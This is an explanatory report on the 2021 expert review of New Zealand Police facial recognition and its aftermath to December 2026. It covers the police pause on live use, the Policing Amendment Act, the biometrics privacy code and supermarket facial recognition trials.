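1. **Continue to pause any consideration of live automated FRT.** Police should do this formally, for a minimum period, and announce it. Before reconsidering, they should have a strictly necessary purpose, consult the people most affected and consider less intrusive alternatives. They should also deal with the effects on Māori and young people, and assure accuracy, oversight and redress for mistakes. The reviewers warned that these conditions might never all be met at once.
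2. **Review the collection and retention of facial images.** Police should bring their scattered instructions into one set of guidelines, consider special rules for images of children, and report the ethnicity of the people whose images they hold.
3. **Strengthen the process for approving technology.** A named person should be accountable for each technology that police approve.
4. **Keep overseeing systems after approval.** Police logged searches of community camera networks, for example, but may not have checked the logs regularly.
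5. **Uphold te Tiriti (the Treaty of Waitangi) in partnership with Māori.** Police should treat unequal effects on Māori as a high risk, and invest in research alongside Māori on whether FRT is accurate and appropriate.
6. **Be transparent.** Police should publish their assessments and tell people when they may be subject to FRT. They might also fund a citizens' panel like one in Britain, where 50 people heard from experts and debated biometrics.
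7. **Publish a policy on surveillance in public places.** It should explain when officers may capture someone's image and when they need a warrant, and it should cover online spaces too.
8. **Set rules for using other organisations' systems.** Police should follow the same rules for a shop's FRT as for their own, so that they cannot use it as a loophole.
9. **Build an ethical culture.** Recruits and serving staff need training, because an officer could film a CCTV screen on a phone and run a face search privately.
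10. **Keep watch on new technology.** Police should decide in advance how accurate, effective and publicly acceptable a system would have to be.

The pause in the first recommendation also covers processing footage within seconds or minutes. The reviewers treated such processing as live because officers could still act on the footage immediately.

The accompanying risk scale adds a fourth level, "unacceptable", to the three in the 2020 report, for uses such as tracking individuals or profiling their moods. Some of its ratings conflict. It lists retrospective analysis of lawfully obtained material as medium risk and any use of footage from public places as high risk, so a search of street CCTV fits both. It also rates "isolated" live use, at a particular time and place, as medium risk, although the first recommendation describes live FRT as high risk. Police planning a short trial at one event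 could have cited the lower rating.

### What police accepted

New Zealand Police published the review on 9 December 2021 and accepted all ten recommendations. In *Police release findings from independent expert review of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), they promised not to deploy live FRT and to consult the public before changing that position.

The police response was less strict than the review in some places. The release set no minimum period for the pause and did not adopt the reviewers' list of conditions. Lynch and Chen had told police to avoid FRT systems that rely on images from social media and other open sources, calling this use "high risk and very problematic". Police acknowledged the risks of false matches and privacy breaches, but said they would "continue to assess use of this technology". They also agreed only "in principle" to apply their own rules to other organisations'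 systems.

New Zealand Police continued to use retrospective FRT. They said specialist, trained teams used it on lawfully obtained footage to find a known person of interest. Police also kept matching faces against a database, which they said improved the "scale and speed" of searches that staff already did by hand. Lynch and Chen had largely accepted this reasoning. They rated the risk of searching stored footage as medium to low, provided that trained people made the final decisions, and noted that people could check the results. They also expected police to run more of these searches as costs fell.

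### The coverage and Lynch's comments

The headline of RNZ's *Review prompts police to halt plans to use facial recognition technology* (2021) was misleading because the review had found no formal plans for live use, and police were keeping retrospective use. The article itself was more careful, saying in its opening sentence that police would still use the technology on stored footage and reporting the warnings about Māori, protest and unlawful searches. RNZ described Lynch and Chen as "two leading critics of this country's lax laws around digital surveillance", but the words it attributed to them came from the review, not an interview.

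In Victoria University of Wellington's *Expert review puts spotlight on police use of facial recognition technology* (2021), Lynch said she was pleased that police had accepted the recommendations, and that a principled approach could help them avoid problems seen in countries that used facial recognition more widely. But she said New Zealand had to address "wider questions" about the technology "at a state level", particularly its use by private companies. Gibbons spoke to the researchers and police for Policing Insight, and in *NZ Police follow report recommendations* gave concerns about accuracy, Māori and the law as the reasons for the pause.

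Amnesty International's New Zealand branch welcomed the review. In its *People have a right to privacy and freedom of assembly*, campaigns director Lisa Woods said the technology had "significant potential to breach human rights" and that effective regulation was crucial. Police policies alone would not provide that regulation.

### A police pause and a statute

A year earlier, Lynch and her co-authors had proposed a moratorium on police use of live facial recognition alongside changes to the law. The pause gave her part of this, but police had imposed it themselves and could end it. Biometric Update's *No live facial recognition for New Zealand Police in self-regulation pledge* contrasted this self-regulation with the legislation that other governments were proposing.

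A statute could have required police to get independent authorisation for each use, let an outside body inspect them, and provided a remedy for people they scanned unlawfully. Police had promised to consult the public before lifting the pause, but nobody outside the force had a clear way to enforce that promise. The pause also did not cover shops or other government agencies.

The review did not press for legislation, partly because police had asked for advice on their own policies and safeguards. Lynch and Chen did note that New Zealand lagged behind other countries in regulating biometrics, and they told police to expect new law or guidance in the short to medium term.

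Police kept the restriction on live use in their first facial recognition policy, which RNZ's *NZ Police finally has facial recognition policy* (2024) reported in August 2024. The policy still provided no external oversight.

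## Lynch's police and oversight roles and the later debates, mid-2022 to December 2026

In 2022 Lynch left Victoria University of Wellington to work for New Zealand Police, which she had just reviewed. University College Cork describes her post as a senior leadership role and dates it from 2022 to 2024. She was academic director of the Royal New Zealand Police College, according to New Zealand Police's *Expert panel on emergent technologies*.

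She then returned to Ireland to become a lecturer in law, innovation and technology in Cork, and she is now a professor. The law firm Matheson funds her position. In April 2025 she joined the Policing and Community Safety Authority, which oversees the Irish national police. She remains a research fellow at her old faculty in Wellington.

### The police Expert Panel

Lynch is also on New Zealand Police's Expert Panel on Emergent Technologies, but sources differ on whether she chairs it. Her university profile lists her as chair. In May 2026 the police website listed Michael Macaulay, a professor of public administration in Wellington, as chair and Lynch as one of five other members. The website may have been out of date, since it still called her a lecturer.

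Police announced the panel in March 2021, during the reforms that followed the Clearview trial. Its first chair was Colin Gavaghan, one of the academics who had written about the trial. New Zealand Police's *Expert panel on technology confirms terms of reference* (2021) describes the panel's role as advising the Police Commissioner on the ethics of new technologies and algorithms that police refer to it.

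The panel's advice does not appear to be binding. New Zealand Police's *Trial or adoption of new policing technology* (2024) sets out how officers get approval for a new tool. A technology assurance team checks the proposal against ten principles, including necessity, lawfulness and proportionality. An internal security and privacy group then decides whether to approve it, and a senior executive or a second internal group decides whether to endorse that approval. Staff may ask for the panel's advice during this process, but the policy does not require them to seek or follow it.

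A consultancy reviewed the panel in May 2023 and found that its advice had improved some proposals and led police to drop others. The consultants could not fully judge the panel's effectiveness because few of the technologies had gone from development to use. They recommended regular public reporting and more expertise on the Treaty of Waitangi.

The panel has advised on a tool for analysing social media, number-plate recognition and police use of generative AI. The only item on the published list specifically about FRT is the draft of Lynch and Chen's 2021 review. Police receive the panel's advice in confidence and publish it where they can, so there is little public record of what Lynch has contributed as a member.

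### Lynch's later comments

No comments by Lynch in New Zealand media from after 2022 were found, although some may exist. Her clearest later statement on live FRT is in *Dr Nessa Lynch*, an interview in the overseas trade publication Policing Insight. The interview is undated but gives her Cork job title, so it probably dates from 2024 or later. James Sweetland interviewed her for a report on police use of facial recognition around the world, which drew on 34 interviews.

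The headline quotes her as saying that live facial recognition is "a choice, not a zero-sum game", and that there may be "other ways of achieving those results". She seems to mean that a police force can decline the technology and still pursue the crimes it hopes to solve. The 2021 review had also asked police to consider alternatives. Her comments suggest that working for police had not persuaded her that live facial recognition was inevitable.

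### The photographing inquiry and *Tamiefuna*

The reports of officers photographing young Māori led to a joint inquiry by the IPCA and the Privacy Commissioner, who published their findings in September 2022. They found officers "routinely taking, using and retaining photographs when it is not lawful". *Privacy Commissioner’s submission to the Justice Committee on the Policing Amendment Bill* (2026) states that more than half of the intelligence photographs police had kept were of Māori.

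The Commissioner had issued a compliance notice in 2021, ordering police to fix their practices. By mid-2026 police had met every requirement except deleting all the photographs they had collected unlawfully. Their information systems could not find them all, which limits the value of a rule on deleting images. Lynch and Chen had found a similar problem with officers' phones in 2021.

Since March 2026, officers have had to record policing activities in a digital notebook. When they take a photograph with it, they must select "investigation" or "noting" as the reason. This should make new photographs easier to trace, but the two categories are too broad to show whether a particular photograph was justified.

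Parliament's Justice Committee summarised the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in *Tamiefuna v R* in its report on the *Policing Amendment Bill* (2026). The court found that police had carried out a search by taking photographs to gather intelligence, and that the search was unreasonable under section 21 of the Bill of Rights Act. The court also said it was important to preserve "a sufficient zone of privacy" even in public places.

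*Tamiefuna* strengthens Lynch and Chen's argument that police FRT might count as a search, although the case was not about facial recognition. The decision means police can no longer assume that an image is outside section 21 just because they took it in public.

However, the ruling does not settle the status of live FRT. The court gave weight to how police would use an image, and a system that immediately deletes non-matching faces differs from an officer keeping a photograph for future investigations. Police would find it harder to make that distinction for faces on a watchlist.

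### The Policing Amendment Bill

The Government responded with the Policing Amendment Bill, introduced on 18 March 2026. Its explanatory note said that *Tamiefuna* and the joint inquiry had narrowed the law and created uncertainty, and that the Bill would "reaffirm" a longstanding ability to record in public places and collect information for lawful purposes. In *The Policing Amendment Bill Proposed changes 2026*, New Zealand Police complained that they had less freedom than ordinary people to record images in public, and said the Bill created no new powers.

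The New Zealand Police Association's *Bill would restore frontline certainty* (2026) also supported it. Steve Watt, the association's president, said officers needed assurance about what information they could collect and store.

The Bill allowed any police employee, not only a sworn constable, to record images and sounds in public places "by any means" for a policing purpose. It permitted recording for "an intelligence purpose" but did not define the term. Employees lawfully on private property could record whatever they could see or hear without a surveillance device. To collect information for intelligence, an employee only had to consider that it "will or may support" police work.

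The Bill appears to do more than restore the old position. The Justice Committee, which recommended by majority that the Bill pass, acknowledged that the Bill went further than most people had understood the law to go before *Tamiefuna*. The New Zealand Law Society likewise said in *Policing Amendment Bill* (2026) that the changes went beyond a response to the judgment and the inquiry. In *TLANZ submission on the Policing Amendment Bill* (2026), the Law Association accepted the need for certainty but wanted safeguards, because police can collect, keep and analyse images systematically.

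Michael Webster, the Privacy Commissioner, opposed the Bill's provisions on collecting information. The Privacy Act allows agencies to collect personal information only when it is necessary for a lawful purpose, and he argued that the Bill would replace this test with a weaker one. He gave the example of officers attending a family violence call-out and recording unrelated people in the house, which might discourage victims from calling. In The Lawyer Mag's *Privacy commissioner seeks limits on intelligence-gathering powers in police amendment bill* (2026), he questioned how much of this would be "bulk collection of images of people going about their lawful daily lives".

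Police proposed using internal policies as safeguards. Webster replied that the public could not be sure future police leaders would keep those policies, and that only police could enforce them. Lynch had made much the same argument in 2020 about assurances on live FRT.

Webster also criticised the lack of consultation with Māori. According to the official impact statement, police had not engaged with them, despite data showing that the Bill could affect them. He warned that police would find it easier to build a database in which Māori were over-represented. In 2020, Lynch and her co-authors had identified such over-representation as a risk in face searches.

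The committee made the collection of personal information subject to the first four privacy principles, which include the necessity test. It also specified that the public recording power did not exempt police from needing a surveillance warrant, and required an independent review after three years. These changes addressed part of Webster's objection about collection, but did not add the specific limits he wanted on keeping and reusing images.

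Webster had suggested regulations to set those limits. The committee "seriously considered" this but decided against it. Police had advised that existing laws were sufficient and that new regulations could delay the recording provisions by at least two years. Labour opposed the Bill, partly because police had not shown that they could store, find and permanently delete images. The Greens said the Bill was designed to overturn a decision of the country's highest court.

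The Governor-General signed the Bill into law as the Policing Amendment Act on 24 September 2026, according to the New Zealand Parliament. Under the committee's timetable, the Act would come into force six months later, on 24 March 2027, so police should not yet have the new recording powers. The committee's version gave police clearer authority to gather images, but it set no rules for facial recognition and did not say when police could run software on those images.

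### The police pause on live use

There is no public sign that police have ended their pause on live FRT, but there is also no recent confirmation that it continues. The last firm evidence is the August 2024 policy, which kept the restriction. On the web page that hosts Lynch and Chen's review, police say a policy governs the use of FRT but do not give their current position on live use.

In June 2026, the newest item on a list of technology announcements by New Zealand Police was the December 2021 release announcing the pause. This is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because the list omits the 2024 policy. Starting live use without an announcement would also break the police's promise to consult the public first.

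Police have shown some interest in reopening the debate. In February 2024, Biometric Update's *New Zealand grocery stores adding facial recognition police want open discussion* quoted Deputy Commissioner Tania Kura as saying she could see benefits in facial recognition but wondered how to balance them with individual rights. She thought New Zealand probably needed an open discussion.

Lynch and Chen could not find evidence of public opinion in 2021, but some is now available. In a survey published in March 2025, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner found that 41% of respondents, and 52% of Māori respondents, were concerned about law enforcement using FRT in public places. The higher figure for Māori supports the reviewers' expectation that Māori would have particular concerns, but the survey does not show that most New Zealanders oppose police use.

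### The biometrics code

Private companies adopted live FRT while police held back. In 2022, under Webster, the Privacy Commissioner's office moved from Edwards's view that existing law already covered biometric data towards a code of practice. Lynch and her co-authors had suggested such a code in their 2020 report, but that does not show the report caused the change. In an announcement, Matheson credited her with "significant influence on law, policy, and practice" but gave no example.

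The Biometric Processing Privacy Code took effect on 3 November 2025 for new systems. News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) reports that organisations already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply. Organisations must show that their use of biometrics is necessary and proportionate, and that they have considered less intrusive options. The code changes how the Privacy Act's principles apply to biometrics, so the Commissioner can investigate complaints and take compliance action.

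### The Foodstuffs trial

The first large trial of live FRT in New Zealand supermarkets began before the code existed. Foodstuffs North Island, the cooperative behind Pak'nSave and New World in the North Island, ran it in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Cameras compared shoppers' faces with each store's watchlist of people who had engaged in seriously harmful behaviour, particularly violence.

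Webster published his inquiry into the trial in June 2025. The system had scanned 225,972,004 faces, including repeat scans of the same people, and deleted 99.999% of them within a minute. It produced 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them as matches. Staff did not confirm the other 534, or about 31%, though some of those may have been correct matches that they could not verify.

Even if all 534 unconfirmed alerts were mistakes, the system made only one mistake per roughly 423,000 scans. That total includes repeated scans of the same person, so the error rate looks lower than it would if each shopper were counted once.

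Webster found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. The intrusion was high because the cameras collected every visitor's face, but he judged that the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. Stores could not share watchlists or put children or people they thought vulnerable on them, and two trained staff had to check every alert. During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the score needed for an alert from 90% to 92.5% to reduce mistakes.

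He was less certain about bias. Overseas developers had built the software without training it on the New Zealand population, so his office could not be completely confident that it was accurate for Māori and Pacific people. Lynch and Chen had raised the same problem about police systems in 2021.

### From one trial to many shops

The trial stores kept using the system, and Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition* shows that the company has since extended it to other stores. Foodstuffs South Island completed a three-month trial in three Christchurch supermarkets in January 2026. Its *Facial Recognition* reported 531 confirmed matches with repeat offenders, no misidentifications and a fall in harmful incidents. The company used these findings, which were its own, to justify introducing the technology in more stores.

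By about March 2026 the two cooperatives had permanent systems in 28 supermarkets, and Briscoe Group was running a year-long trial in 18 homeware and sports stores, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Facial recognition tech trialled at Briscoes, Rebel Sport*. In June, Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026) reported that the hardware chain Bunnings was using FRT in 32 North Island stores.

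1News' *Woolworths explores facial recognition technology for Aussie stores* (2026) reported that Woolworths, the other big supermarket group, had first tested the technology at its support office in Auckland. It tried systems from four suppliers to assess their accuracy and how alerts reached staff. On 4 December 2026 the company told RNZ it was running a trial at its Takanini and Mount Roskill supermarkets in Auckland. It said incidents involving weapons in its stores had risen 360% in four years.

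The Woolworths system checks shoppers against store watchlists, and a person reviews each alert before staff act. Denva Wren, Woolworths' head of safety, said the company wanted to make sure there was no bias, particularly against Māori and Pacific communities. News Wire reported that Woolworths had not said how long the trial would last or whether the company would extend it.

Webster calls supermarkets essential services, so FRT there is hard to avoid. The 2020 report had treated that difficulty as a sign of higher risk. A shopper who objects to FRT can go elsewhere, but that choice becomes less useful as more chains adopt the technology.

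### The remaining regulation gap

The biometrics code partly closes the gap for private companies. A supermarket that wants to match faces must now meet specific requirements, whereas previously only the general principles of the Privacy Act applied. The code does not require a licence or advance approval from the Commissioner for each system. The Government was also considering further safeguards for retailers but had not settled them by December 2026.

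The code's value against police is less certain. In its submission, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner warned that the Policing Amendment Bill might affect how the code applied to police. The committee's decision to keep the first four privacy principles should reduce that risk, but the amendment refers only to the principles in the Act and not to the code, so how the code applies to police could still be disputed.

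For police, Parliament has now dealt with part of what Lynch called the regulation gap, mainly by authorising them to collect images. The new provisions set no fixed periods for keeping those images, and the older provisions on photographs of people in custody cover only some of the face images police hold. Neither the code nor the new provisions require a warrant or independent approval before police search a face database. Police still decide through their own policy whether to use live FRT.
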